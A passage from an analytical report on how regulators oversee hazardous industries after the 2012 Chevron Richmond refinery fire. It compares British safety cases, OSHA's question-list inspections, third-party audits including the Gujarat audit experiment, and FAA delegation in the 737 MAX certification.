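The investigators cited Britain as their example of this approach working in practice. Their best-known figure is that the HSE spent 80 to 150 days a year inspecting each of the country's ten or so refineries. This comes from the CSB's March 2007 report on Texas City, so it describes practice in the mid-2000s. The HSE's team included general regulatory inspectors and specialists in process safety, mechanical engineering, electrical equipment and instruments, and human factors (how people and equipment work together). The May 2014 draft adds that assessing a new offshore safety case typically takes 100 to 300 hours, but gives no source.

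Three CSB staff and one Board member visited Britain in March 2014 and brought back a more detailed account of how the HSE assesses safety reports. Each HSE specialist reads the part of a company's report that covers their own discipline, using a manual that the companies can also see. The specialists then meet to compare conclusions and decide whether any deficiency is serious. If one is, the HSE issues a formal notice requiring the company to fix it. The HSE also uses the assessment to help plan visits, during which inspectors check whether the site does what the report describes.

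The HSE told the visitors that it inspected each refinery 10 to 15 times a year and that its onshore inspectors spent about 70 percent of their time inspecting. One lead inspector said that almost every safety report failed at the first attempt, and that the argument with the company afterwards was worth more than the report. Three or four times a year, the HSE ordered a site to stop operating. All of this is the regulator's own account, and a high rate of first rejections could also mean that companies submit a thin report and wait to see what the inspector demands.

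It is harder to show that the British approach prevents accidents. An evaluation that the HSE commissioned in 1999 found that offshore accidents had fallen since safety cases came in, but that oil prices, the amount of drilling and the industry's own efforts might account for some of the change. Leaks of oil and gas from British offshore installations declined between 2000 and 2013, but were rising again when the CSB's staff visited. A presidential commission found that between 2004 and 2009 the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

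The insurer Swiss Re put American losses from refinery accidents at three times those in a group of other countries. But that group included Japan, Egypt and the Gulf states as well as Europe, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one kind of regulation. Britain has had disasters under its regime too, including the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in December 2005, after which the HSE put more weight on inspections. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of inspectors' knowledge. British workers, for example, elect safety representatives with a legal right to investigate accidents and carry out inspections, which could explain part of any difference.

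### Whether American agencies could afford it

Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, has argued that agencies in the United States lack the resources for safety cases. Staffing figures support her objection if the regime has to cover every hazardous plant. The HSE had about 105 inspectors for some 300 offshore installations. At the same ratio, the 8,970 plants that OSHA counts under the PSM standard would need more than 3,100 inspectors, nearly three times the agency's federal enforcement staff. Many of those plants are much simpler than an oil platform, so the number needed would be lower, but it would still be unrealistic.

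The staffing estimate is different for refineries alone. If the British figure of 80 to 150 days means eight-hour days of one person's work, each refinery would take 640 to 1,200 hours a year. At 1,500 productive hours per inspector, California's 14 refineries would need between six and eleven inspectors, and the country's 150 or so refineries between 64 and 120. Reading the safety reports would add little. At 300 hours for each refinery every five years, California would need 840 hours a year, about half of one inspector's time. A refinery's report may well take longer to read than an offshore one, but even ten times as many hours would take fewer than six people.

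There is a reasonable argument for starting with refineries, which made up about 1 percent of the sites in the EPA's programme but had 234 recordable accidents between 2000 and 2010, more than any other industry. Even so, a small state would struggle to provide the mix of skills. If five specialists shared a British-style inspection equally, a state with one refinery would need each for only three to six weeks a year, so it would have to borrow them from a neighbour or the federal government.

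The investigators responded to concerns about money by saying that the industry can pay. In 2014 federal law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to recover at least 90 percent of its budget through fees. California had already begun charging refineries for its new inspectors. Steinzor's objection is therefore strongest against a general regime for chemical plants, and fairly weak against one for a few large sites with wealthy owners. Even if fees funded the posts, qualified people might not apply.

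### A divided Board

The Board first considered the proposal in Richmond on 15 January 2014 and split two to one. Rogers (2014) reported in *Richmond* that the chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, cast the only vote to adopt it. Moure-Eraso thought the existing system was clearly not working. Beth Rosenberg called the safety case a long-term plan when California needed "more immediate remedies", and thought it might be insufficient and needlessly complex. Mark Griffon wanted more study after critical comments from industry and scientists. He also wanted more recommendations on strengthening state and county regulators' existing enforcement powers.

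The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, told the meeting that a safety case regime would add complexity and uncertainty without guaranteed benefits. Some labour representatives feared instead that sweeping reform would prove infeasible and draw effort away from practical changes, such as faster appeals and larger fines. They had some grounds for this, as George Miller, a Californian congressman, wrote to the CSB that employers in the state did not have to correct violations while they appealed, and that Chevron had appealed its citations. However, larger fines would have made no difference to the three planned visits before the fire, because the inspectors found nothing to fine.

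The Board gave its staff 120 days to respond. It asked for an expert panel like the one that examined BP after Texas City. The staff advised against it, partly because that panel had cost about $30 million, which BP paid. The staff sent back the May draft, with the evidence from Britain and a rewritten recommendation in an appendix. The Board unanimously adopted a final version, issued its recommendations on 5 November and published the report five days later.

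The main recommendation to California changed a good deal along the way:

| | Proposal, January 2014 | Staff rewrite, May 2014 | Adopted text, November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company writes | A case for safety | A comprehensive process safety report | A comprehensive process hazard analysis |
| What the regulator does with it | Reviews it and requires improvements before accepting it | Reviews it and requires improvements before accepting it | Reviews it thoroughly |
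| Goal for risk | As low as reasonably practicable | As low as reasonably practicable | As low as reasonably practicable "or similar" |
| The regulator | Independent, well funded, well staffed and technically competent | The same | The same, with a means of sustained funding |

The adopted wording, given in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, does not contain the words "safety case". The Board's publicity changed in the same way. *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area*, which announced the first draft in December 2013, urged California to adopt the safety case regime by name. *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014) refers instead to a more "robust and adaptive" approach. The Oil & Gas Journal missed the change, reporting in *CSB releases final report on Chevron Richmond refinery fire* (2014)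 that the Board was still calling for a safety case regime.

Under the January proposal, a refinery's document would not have been accepted unless it satisfied an expert reader. The adopted text dropped that condition along with the name. An expert still reads the document, but the recommendation does not specify what happens if the expert is unconvinced. The Board still criticized the inspectorate, finding that Cal/OSHA had lacked the money to employ a well-staffed, multidisciplinary team that could inspect PSM plants thoroughly.

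### What California changed

The state acted on staffing first. Wilson (2014), in slides for California's labour department, reported that the process safety unit had 27 staff in December 2014, up from 11 in 2012. The 2012 figure is higher than the CSB's count of seven inspectors and a manager, perhaps because it includes support staff. In September 2014, the unit's staff attended an advanced course on refineries at a refinery in Benicia. The legislature also passed a law that gives regulators detailed information about refineries' major maintenance shutdowns, which are the main opportunity to replace worn pipes.

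Since 1 October 2017, new rules have required refineries to review how their equipment could corrode, crack or otherwise degrade, and to examine in their hazard analyses whether safeguards are effective. Refineries must also look for the root causes of serious incidents and near misses, and consider more effective controls before settling for weaker ones. If these rules had applied in 2009, Chevron would have violated them with a hazard analysis that left out corrosion and merely listed safeguards. An inspector could have cited the omission without showing that the pipe was thin.

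The rules do much less to ensure that an expert regulator scrutinizes the refineries' work. Refineries have to send their hazard analyses to Cal/OSHA only if it asks for them, and Cal/OSHA does not have to review the analyses or inspect the refineries. The refineries audit their own compliance every three years.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board nevertheless closed its main recommendation in July 2021 as an "acceptable alternative", and its *Board Action Report* (2026) records that it closed another recommendation to California in March 2026. The Board reasoned in 2021 that Cal/OSHA already had the authority to carry out inspections "should they desire to do so". Cal/OSHA also had that authority before the fire, when it spent 150 hours on planned visits to the Richmond refinery in more than six years.

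## The case for standard questions and targeted visits

After Texas City, OSHA had few inspector hours to spread over thousands of plants. It chose to write down the questions an expert would ask and send trained generalists to ask them at more sites. Some serious failings, such as an untested relief valve, are quick to find. If many are like that, most of the benefit comes early in a visit, and the later hours would do more good at another plant. Companies that expect a visit also have a reason to fix problems beforehand.

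The argument holds only if the questions cover the failings that cause accidents. OSHA came to rely on this argument gradually, after trying two more demanding methods.

### The open-ended inspection of 1992

OSHA's 1992 directive called its main method Program Quality Verification. Inspectors read the company's written programme for each of the standard's 14 elements and compared it with good industry practice. They then picked one or more processes and used records, interviews and observation to verify that employees followed the programme. They already had a list of yes-or-no questions, but it covered the whole standard. They also had to find out why managers had chosen their priorities. OSHA pointed out that replacing one valve with a different type can affect 11 of the elements, and expected inspectors to follow such a change through a representative number of them. OSHA (1994) explained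 in a letter that the method included a complete audit of at least one process and was not a routine inspection.

OSHA never expected to make many of these inspections. Each region put forward five plants a year from the industries with the most accidents, and headquarters chose among them. OSHA acknowledged in its *PSM Covered Chemical Facilities National Emphasis Program* (2017) that it had carried out very few. Accidents, complaints and referrals prompted 73 percent of PSM inspections before 2007, according to *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs* (Marshall, 2012), a set of slides by one of the agency's process safety coordinators.

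### A thousand hours at each refinery

In June 2007 OSHA began a campaign of planned refinery inspections under its *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007). The program replaced the open-ended search with two lists of questions, which inspectors applied to one or more units at each refinery. OSHA published one list and left it unchanged, but kept the other secret and planned to change it every two to four weeks.

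OSHA planned to visit every refinery under federal jurisdiction within two years, except those in its voluntary scheme for model employers. It scheduled 60 percent of the visits for the second year so that it could train more inspectors first. The round took four years. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reported that OSHA planned to inspect 81 refineries. At about 1,000 hours each, that comes to 81,000 hours, or a year's work for 54 inspectors.

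The programme ended in 2011, once OSHA had inspected all the eligible refineries. OSHA concluded that the method took significant resources, though it did not say that it stopped for lack of staff. When it next planned refinery inspections, it used a method that needed fewer resources.

### Shorter visits under the chemical programme

OSHA had been testing that less intensive method since July 2009 at chemical plants in New England, Idaho and three Midwestern states. It extended the programme nationwide in November 2011 and added refineries in January 2017. In *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs*, Barab (2012) described the aim as "a larger number of shorter, less resource intensive, inspections".

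Inspectors in the chemical programme ask a small, changing set of questions about the unit they select. The questions differ for ammonia refrigeration, chemical processing and simpler sites such as storage depots. Inspectors also check whether the company has corrected any PSM violations from the previous six years. States that run their own inspections could stay out of the refinery programme, as California did, but when the chemical programme went nationwide in 2011, OSHA required them to adopt it or develop something equally protective.

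### From a list of plants to a citation

Headquarters compiles the list of plants from the EPA's database, a list of explosives manufacturers, OSHA's own record of PSM citations and information from local offices. It assigns about 45 percent of planned inspections to chemical manufacturers, 25 percent to ammonia refrigeration and 30 percent to other sites, and sets a separate target for refineries. Regional offices remove closed plants, model employers and any plant the programme has reached in the past three years. Headquarters then puts the plants in each category in random order, and local offices inspect them in that order.

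When a refinery's turn comes, the inspectors confirm that the PSM standard applies, then ask managers what could cause a catastrophic release and what prevents it. After a walk round the site, the team leader picks a unit based on its age, its chemicals, past incidents and what the operators say. OSHA doesn't want this choice to take long. In 2007 it reminded inspectors that one of the most recent refinery disasters had happened in a unit thought to be one of the safer ones.

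The current questions are secret, but inspectors may still use the published 2007 list when they widen an inspection. The first question is whether the unit's throughput, the volume it processes in a given time, has changed from the original design rate. If it has, the inspector must find out whether the company did a management-of-change review for each change since May 1992. This matters because a relief valve sized for the old flow may be too small for the new one.

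The inspector asks for the original throughput and a list of changes, looks for a review of each, and interviews the unit's process engineer and lead operators to check the answer. The inspector then marks "yes", "no" or "not applicable". A "no" normally leads to a citation if the inspector can also show that the standard applied, that there was a hazard, that the employer knew of it and that employees were exposed to it. Marshall lists, among the violations OSHA had cited, a unit whose throughput had changed by 3,600 barrels without a review.

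An inspector needs little chemistry to get this far. It is harder to judge whether the review listed all the potential effects on safety and health, and whether it considered the relief system. OSHA's guidance lists problems to look for, such as a relief valve that has too little capacity or is subject to back pressure. But an inspector who cannot follow the company's calculations can confirm only that the company did them.

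### What OSHA found, and how fast

OSHA expected the refinery lists to yield more inspections "with potentially fewer violations". Instead, inspectors found nearly five times as many violations per visit as in earlier PSM inspections:

| Inspections | Citations per inspection | Proposed fines per inspection | Hours per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSM inspections before 2007 | 2.3 | $2,950 | Not given |
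| Refinery programme | 11.2 | $76,800 | About 1,000 |
| Chemical programme, to November 2011 | 8.4 | $31,600 | 195 to 360 (estimate) |

The first three columns come from Marshall's slides, which give no hours for the chemical programme. The estimate comes from OSHA's index for weighting inspections. OSHA (2019) sets out the original formula, in which 27.8 hours and 36 days are the averages for all inspections:

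weight = (hours ÷ 27.8 + days from start to finish ÷ 36) ÷ 2

OSHA gave process safety inspections a weight of seven. If these inspections exceeded the average by the same factor in hours and in days, they took about 195 hours each. If they lasted no more days than other inspections, so that all the extra weight came from hours, they took about 360 hours each. Both figures could be too high, because OSHA set some weights partly by an inspection's importance.

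On these estimates, the chemical programme produced between 2.3 and 4.3 citations per 100 inspector hours, against 1.1 in the refinery programme. Most of that advantage may be an illusion. The average of 8.4 leaves out inspections that ended without a citation, and about 40 percent of the citations were for breaches of other rules, such as those on respirators and machine guards. Counting only PSM citations, the rate falls to between 1.4 and 2.6. At 360 hours a visit, the chemical programme would lose its lead if slightly more than one inspection in five found nothing. (The refinery average may include some citations under other rules too, which would help the chemical programme.)

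Even with perfect figures, citations per hour would be a poor guide to where OSHA should spend its time, because a missing guard rail and an unreviewed change to a reactor each count as one citation. An OSHA official quoted by EHS Today put the national average at three violations per inspection. At 25 hours per inspection, that is 12 per 100 hours, more than ten times the rate at refineries. If OSHA followed this measure, it would stop inspecting refineries and spend its time on building sites.

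The figure of 2.3 for earlier inspections is hard to compare with the others. It combines the few comprehensive inspections with a much larger number that followed complaints or accidents, and inspectors often looked only at the subject of the complaint. The mix of sites also differed, since ammonia refrigeration accounted for 41 percent of the chemical programme's inspections. In 2007 OSHA also told its staff to consider citing every provision that a single hazard violated, which adds citations without uncovering another hazard. A plant that receives no citations may still have a fault that inspectors did not ask about.

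Accident rates after inspections would be better evidence. Because local offices inspect plants in random order, OSHA could compare the plants it has inspected with those it has not yet inspected. Major accidents are so rare that this comparison might take many years, although counting smaller releases could produce a result sooner. OSHA planned instead to evaluate the programme from case files and follow-up visits. These can show whether companies corrected the faults that inspectors cited, but not whether the inspections prevented accidents.

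### Who may ask the questions

A qualified person may inspect a site alone or lead a team. Under the 2017 rules, a team leader must have taken three courses at OSHA's training institute (on chemical industry safety, hazard analysis and advanced process safety) and taken part in six PSM inspections. Staff with two courses and three inspections may assess a company's whole programme under a leader's direction. Anyone with less may examine only certain elements, such as training, contractors and welding permits. Managers decide whether an inspection was substantial enough to count, since a trainee learns more at a refinery than at a warehouse.

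These requirements emphasize inspection experience more than knowledge of plants. In 2007, team leaders needed a background in chemical safety or in running large inspections, and having worked in the industry was one way to qualify. Under the 2017 rules, an engineer who joins OSHA after 20 years at a refinery may advise a team on anything but cannot lead it before completing the courses and the six inspections. OSHA recommends its courses even to experienced recruits so that they learn its procedures. This is reasonable because an engineer who has never written a citation may write one that fails on appeal. But the rules also allow someone who has never worked in a plant to lead a refinery inspection.

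By 2019 OSHA had trained 411 federal and 293 state staff in process safety, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The federal staff had taken an average of 2.0 courses and the state staff 1.6. A new team leader needs three courses and six inspections. If everyone counted had taken at least one course, at most about half of the federal staff and 30 percent of the state staff could have taken all three, and fewer still would have had the six inspections as well. The total also includes staff who advise companies instead of inspecting them. OSHA had therefore trained many more people who could help with an inspection than people who could lead one.

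### Why the Board settled for less

In 2007 the Board recommended comprehensive inspections of the most dangerous plants. It closed that recommendation on 17 September 2019 as an "acceptable alternative action". It summarised what OSHA had done but gave almost no reasons for its decision, so its thinking has to be inferred.

OSHA had met the request for training fairly well. It had added two process safety courses to its existing two and held the new ones more than 20 times. It had also used the EPA's data to find plants, as the Board wanted. But it had replaced comprehensive inspections with a "gap analysis", its term for a check against selected questions. The Board seems to have accepted more visits by a larger trained staff as a fair substitute for a few exhaustive inspections.

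OSHA's selection of plants was a bigger departure from the request. The Board wanted inspectors to go where a catastrophe was most likely. OSHA decides how many visits each category gets, but within a category a plant with a history of leaks is no more likely to be chosen than a well-run one. Random selection protects the agency from accusations of singling out a company, and its field manual requires "objective or neutral selection criteria" for planned inspections, but a score based on past releases and quantities of chemicals could be just as neutral. The EPA's inspector general had found that, among uninspected sites, accidents were far more likely at the high-risk ones, so OSHA may be giving up a good deal of safety by choosing at random.

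### What a list of questions can miss

Inspectors using a list find a missing procedure more easily than a bad decision, and OSHA's figures give some support to this worry. In the chemical programme, 6.7 percent of PSM citations were for having no written maintenance procedures and 3.7 percent were for failing to correct faulty equipment. In the much longer refinery inspections, the proportions were nearly reversed, at 3.7 and 6.2 percent. Longer visits may give inspectors time to check the equipment as well as the paperwork. But refineries are also more likely than small refrigeration plants to have written procedures, which could explain the pattern just as well.

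OSHA's main reply is that its inspectors look beyond the paperwork. The agency had often found thorough documents but poor practice at refineries and large chemical plants, so it tells inspectors to interview workers and verify that the company does what it has written down. Inspectors may cite any hazard they see, even one not on the list, and may widen the inspection with their manager's agreement. Marshall reports that the questions led to many "off-script" citations. His examples include valves that nobody had sealed open on the lines to and from relief valves, a fault very similar to the one that destroyed the reboiler at Geismar.

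The list can also help inspectors apply expertise they lack. Under the 2007 directive, inspectors were to sample pressure vessels from among the oldest, the hottest and those at the highest pressure. An engineer who knew where vessels fail could write that instruction once, and a generalist could follow it at every refinery. Marshall's slides name only three people on OSHA's national process safety team, so the list was an efficient way to use their knowledge.

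For piping, however, the same directive told inspectors to choose five circuits at random. A generalist using this list at Richmond might easily have missed the corroded line, whereas a specialist would have asked for the hot carbon-steel pipes. OSHA could have added that request to the list, because the industry already understood sulphidation corrosion. It would have been much harder to write a question that exposed a hazard peculiar to one plant, or a review in which six departments ticked every box and overlooked the danger.

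Companies can also prepare for questions they expect. *Chemical NEP Inspection Preparation* (Dreux, 2011), a lawyer's conference talk, offered them lessons from earlier citations. To make preparation harder, OSHA keeps the current question lists secret, changes them periodically and gives inspectors each new one only about a week before it takes effect. But a company can still learn a good deal from past citations, and Marshall's slides rank the provisions that inspectors cited most often.

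Preparing for expected questions can make a plant safer, as when a company tests its relief valves because it expects to be asked about them. Dreux also promised his audience this benefit. But managers may concentrate on the subjects of recent questions, or tidy the records and leave the equipment alone. Changing the list of questions helps with the first problem. Dealing with the second depends on how well the inspector can tell whether a tidy record is accurate.

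Defence lawyers have complained that the method is too strict about documents. Duggar wrote in *OSHA's New Chemical NEP* that even typographical errors could bring serious citations, with fines of up to $12,675 each in 2017. OSHA does tell its staff not to normally classify PSM violations as "other-than-serious". Some document errors matter a great deal, as the missing valves on Williams's diagrams showed, but an inspector needs to understand the process to distinguish them from misprints.

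### The programme in 2026

OSHA has since moved further from the comprehensive inspection. In January 2024 it replaced its old enforcement guidance for the PSM standard and dropped the Program Quality Verification checklist, according to National Law Review's *OSHA Updates Its Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals Instruction*. The chemical emphasis programme appears to have continued. A former OSHA lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026* said the agency had not signalled plans to cancel any of its emphasis programmes. OSHA still favours using these programmes to direct inspections, since it renewed its warehouse programme for five years in August 2026 (Occupational Health & Safety, *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance*, 2026).

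The number of visits may be a bigger problem than the method. Insurance Journal's *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines* (2026) reports that six senators complained that OSHA made 20 percent fewer inspections of all kinds in 2025. According to the agency's totals, inspections fell 13 percent between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years.

Managers may also have had too little reason to choose chemical plants. OSHA's index was meant to correct this, but Kapust (2019), in *Revisions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Weighting System*, announced a cut in the weight for process safety inspections from seven to five. If such an inspection took at least 195 hours, an office earned one unit of credit for every 39 hours or more, compared with about 28 hours for an ordinary inspection. OSHA replaced that index in fiscal 2025 with one that still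 gives process safety extra weight. The number of chemical plants inspectors reach will depend partly on whether the new weight makes up for the longer visits, however good their questions are.

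## The case for relying on outside auditors

OSHA's standard questions let a few inspectors cover more plants. Inspectors can cover even more if the government makes companies hire outside specialists to examine their safety management. The regulator then sets the standard for these third-party audits, decides who is fit to carry them out and checks some of the work.

Relying on outside auditors could greatly reduce the number of public inspectors needed. Inspecting every PSM plant once every five years would take about 880 inspectors. If auditors did that work, about 176 inspectors could repeat one audit in five, or about 44 could repeat one in twenty. The country would still need hundreds of auditors, but audit firms would employ them and companies would pay for the audits.

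A small state cannot keep a corrosion engineer busy all year, but an audit firm with clients in ten states can. An engineer at the firm also sees more plants, which makes it easier to recognise an unusual one. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason not to upset the company being audited.

### Three arrangements in use

The company picks and pays the outsider in each of these arrangements, which differ in what the outsider examines and who sees the result.

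| Arrangement | What the outsider examines | Who picks and pays | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification of British offshore installations | Safety-critical equipment | The operator or owner | The operator or owner; the HSE can inspect the records |
| Audits of American offshore operators | The whole safety management system | The operator | The operator, which must report the findings to the regulator |
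| Audits under the EPA's 2024 rule | Compliance with the Risk Management Program | The company | The company; the EPA can ask to see it |

In Britain, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) require a "verification scheme" for each installation. An independent verifier examines equipment whose failure could cause a major accident, or that is meant to prevent or limit one, such as shutdown valves and fire pumps. The company tests this equipment too. The *Assurance and Verification practitioners' guide 2018* (2018) from Step Change in Safety, a body that brings together offshore employers, workers and the regulator, describes the verifier's job as checking the company's own process.

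The verifier has no legal duties of its own, according to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, which covers an earlier version of the rules. The company must run an effective verification scheme, and HSE inspectors can look at the verifier's work when they inspect the company. This gives managers a reason to hire a good verifier, because they answer for a bad one. It does little to help a verifier who finds a serious fault if the managers ignore the finding. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE reviewed how offshore companies maintained their safety equipment and concluded that verification was not delivering the expected benefits.

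The United States made safety and environmental management systems compulsory for offshore operators after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) oversees these systems. The current rules, in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, require each operator to have an accredited firm audit its system every three years. The operator sends BSEE the audit plan at least 30 days beforehand, and BSEE can change the list of facilities the auditors will visit. Within 60 days of the audit, the operator must submit the findings and a plan for correcting any faults. BSEE can check the corrections, order another audit at the operator's expense, or carry one out itself.

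The auditors' independence is limited. Only the team leader must have no affiliation with the operator, which may fill other places on the team with its own staff. The Center for Offshore Safety, which accredits the audit firms, was set up by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. BSEE recognised the Center as an accreditation body in its *Information to Lessees (ITL) and Operators of Federal Oil and Gas Leases* (2015).

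These audits reach every company. BSEE (2024) reviewed 50 reports from late 2020 to 2023, which covered all the operators then active. OSHA and the EPA reach a far smaller share of chemical plants. But auditors have to visit only 15 percent of an operator's facilities in each audit, or 5 percent a year. At that rate, visiting every platform once would take 20 years.

Auditors see even less of the drilling rigs, although the government made safety management systems compulsory after a disaster on one. Of the 48 rigs active in early 2023, 24 had never had an audit. Operators argued that a newly hired rig had too little to audit, or that a rig whose contract was ending was not worth auditing. BSEE doubted that it had the power to require these audits, although the rules let it change the list of facilities.

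The reports vary in quality. Auditors recorded the same general praise for managers' commitment and openness 25 times, and some repeated very similar compliments in many of their reports. Many of the operators' planned corrections were superficial, such as fixing a document or restocking protective equipment.

The average number of faults per audit fell from 9.2 in the third round to 7.8 in the fourth. BSEE takes this as progress in 12 of the 17 parts of the system. It may be right, but auditors may also have become more lenient, and BSEE cannot rule that out from the auditors' own reports. Its measures of offshore safety performance had levelled off, and some had worsened. BSEE (2025) listed new auditing requirements among its planned rules.

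The EPA's third-party audit requirement is narrower. Companies in the agency's Risk Management Program have long had to audit their own compliance every three years. In February 2024, the EPA added third-party audits for sites that had had a reportable accident. It had adopted a similar requirement in January 2017 and repealed it in December 2019. The 2024 rule gave companies until May 2027 to comply, but the EPA announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the rule.

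In February 2026, EPA proposed to cut back much of the 2024 rule, including the audit provisions. EPA estimated in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that changing those provisions would save companies $1.9 million to $7.5 million a year. That is at most about 3 percent of the proposal's total savings. In an August summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane said it expected a final rule later in the year.

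The EPA argues that the older rules were working. Its main evidence, reported in JD Supra's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*, is that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. This shows that accidents can fall without compulsory outside audits, but not whether they would have fallen further with them. The 2024 rule would not have led to many audits anyway. At the 2023 rate, accidents would trigger audits at no more than 81 of the programme's roughly 11,000 sites a year, and only after something had gone wrong.

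### The Gujarat experiment

Checking whether auditors tell the truth about the companies that pay them requires repeating their work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to do this.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000,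 so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, regardless of the findings. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

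In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found 56 percent of readings within the legal limits, 29 percentage points below the share the auditors had reported. For particulates, a form of air pollution, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19 percent of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have made up figures that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

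The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. But the improvement was incomplete, since 39 percent of the auditors' particulate readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

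About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases just over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of those above ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the 0.21 estimate, which drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1 percent of readings.

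The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, that it brought benefits worth $7,300. They caution that the results might fade after two years, for example if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

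### From pollution readings to management

A company can shop for a lenient auditor whether the auditor measures smoke or reads maintenance records. Random assignment and central payment would make this harder in either case. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly. The three arrangements described earlier share this weakness, although that does not prove their auditors are dishonest.

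The accuracy bonus is harder to apply to safety management systems. A second sample taken from the same chimney ten days later should give broadly similar numbers, so a large gap counts against the auditor. But competent engineers who read the same hazard analysis may honestly disagree about whether it is good enough. If a regulator paid auditors for matching a second opinion, the auditors would learn to predict that opinion and leave out unusual findings, which could be the most valuable ones.

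Much of a safety audit is factual. A second auditor can check whether the company tested a relief valve, finished a management-of-change review before start-up, and fixed a fault it had recorded as fixed. A regulator could tie auditors' pay or accreditation to whether they get such facts right. At Geismar, a second audit of this kind would have exposed an auditor who overlooked the late review of the new valves, but not one who read the checklist and failed to see that the valves could trap pressure in the reboiler.

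Auditors' judgement needs a different test. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Planting a fault in a refinery would be unsafe, but when an accident or complaint reveals a serious hazard, inspectors can check whether the auditor looked there in the last audit. One miss would prove little, but repeated misses by the same firm would be a reason to withdraw its accreditation.

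Safety auditors may also need more time than the Gujarat auditors, who needed about a day per visit. Just understanding a refinery may take weeks. Changing auditors every year would waste much of that effort, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn a client's business. But auditors may then grow friendly with the people they examine, even if their pay no longer depends on those people.

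### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Gujarat's regulator knew exactly what it wanted its auditors to measure. Delegation can fail when a regulator does not understand the work it has delegated, as happened in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner. The agency and its predecessors have let private individuals do part of this work since the 1920s. For decades the FAA appointed engineers who worked for the manufacturers, and they reported to the agency. From 2009, Boeing chose these engineers and a company office managed them. They acted for the FAA while remaining Boeing employees, so they were much less independent than an outside audit firm.

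The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. In its early form, MCAS needed two different signals before it acted and could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time based on readings from a single sensor. False readings from that sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

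The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff had known of the change to MCAS but key certification engineers said they had not. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in the delegation programme.

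The FAA's delegates did not make up for this. In its 2020 report on the MAX, the House Transportation Committee described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS. The pilot called the outcome catastrophic. Certification guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the result but did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of these representatives said they had felt undue pressure.

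FAA engineers who understood MCAS could have asked what would happen if its one sensor failed, but Boeing might not have given them a full answer. The agency lacked both expertise and information, and hiring more experts would have directly fixed only the lack of expertise.

### The defence of delegation

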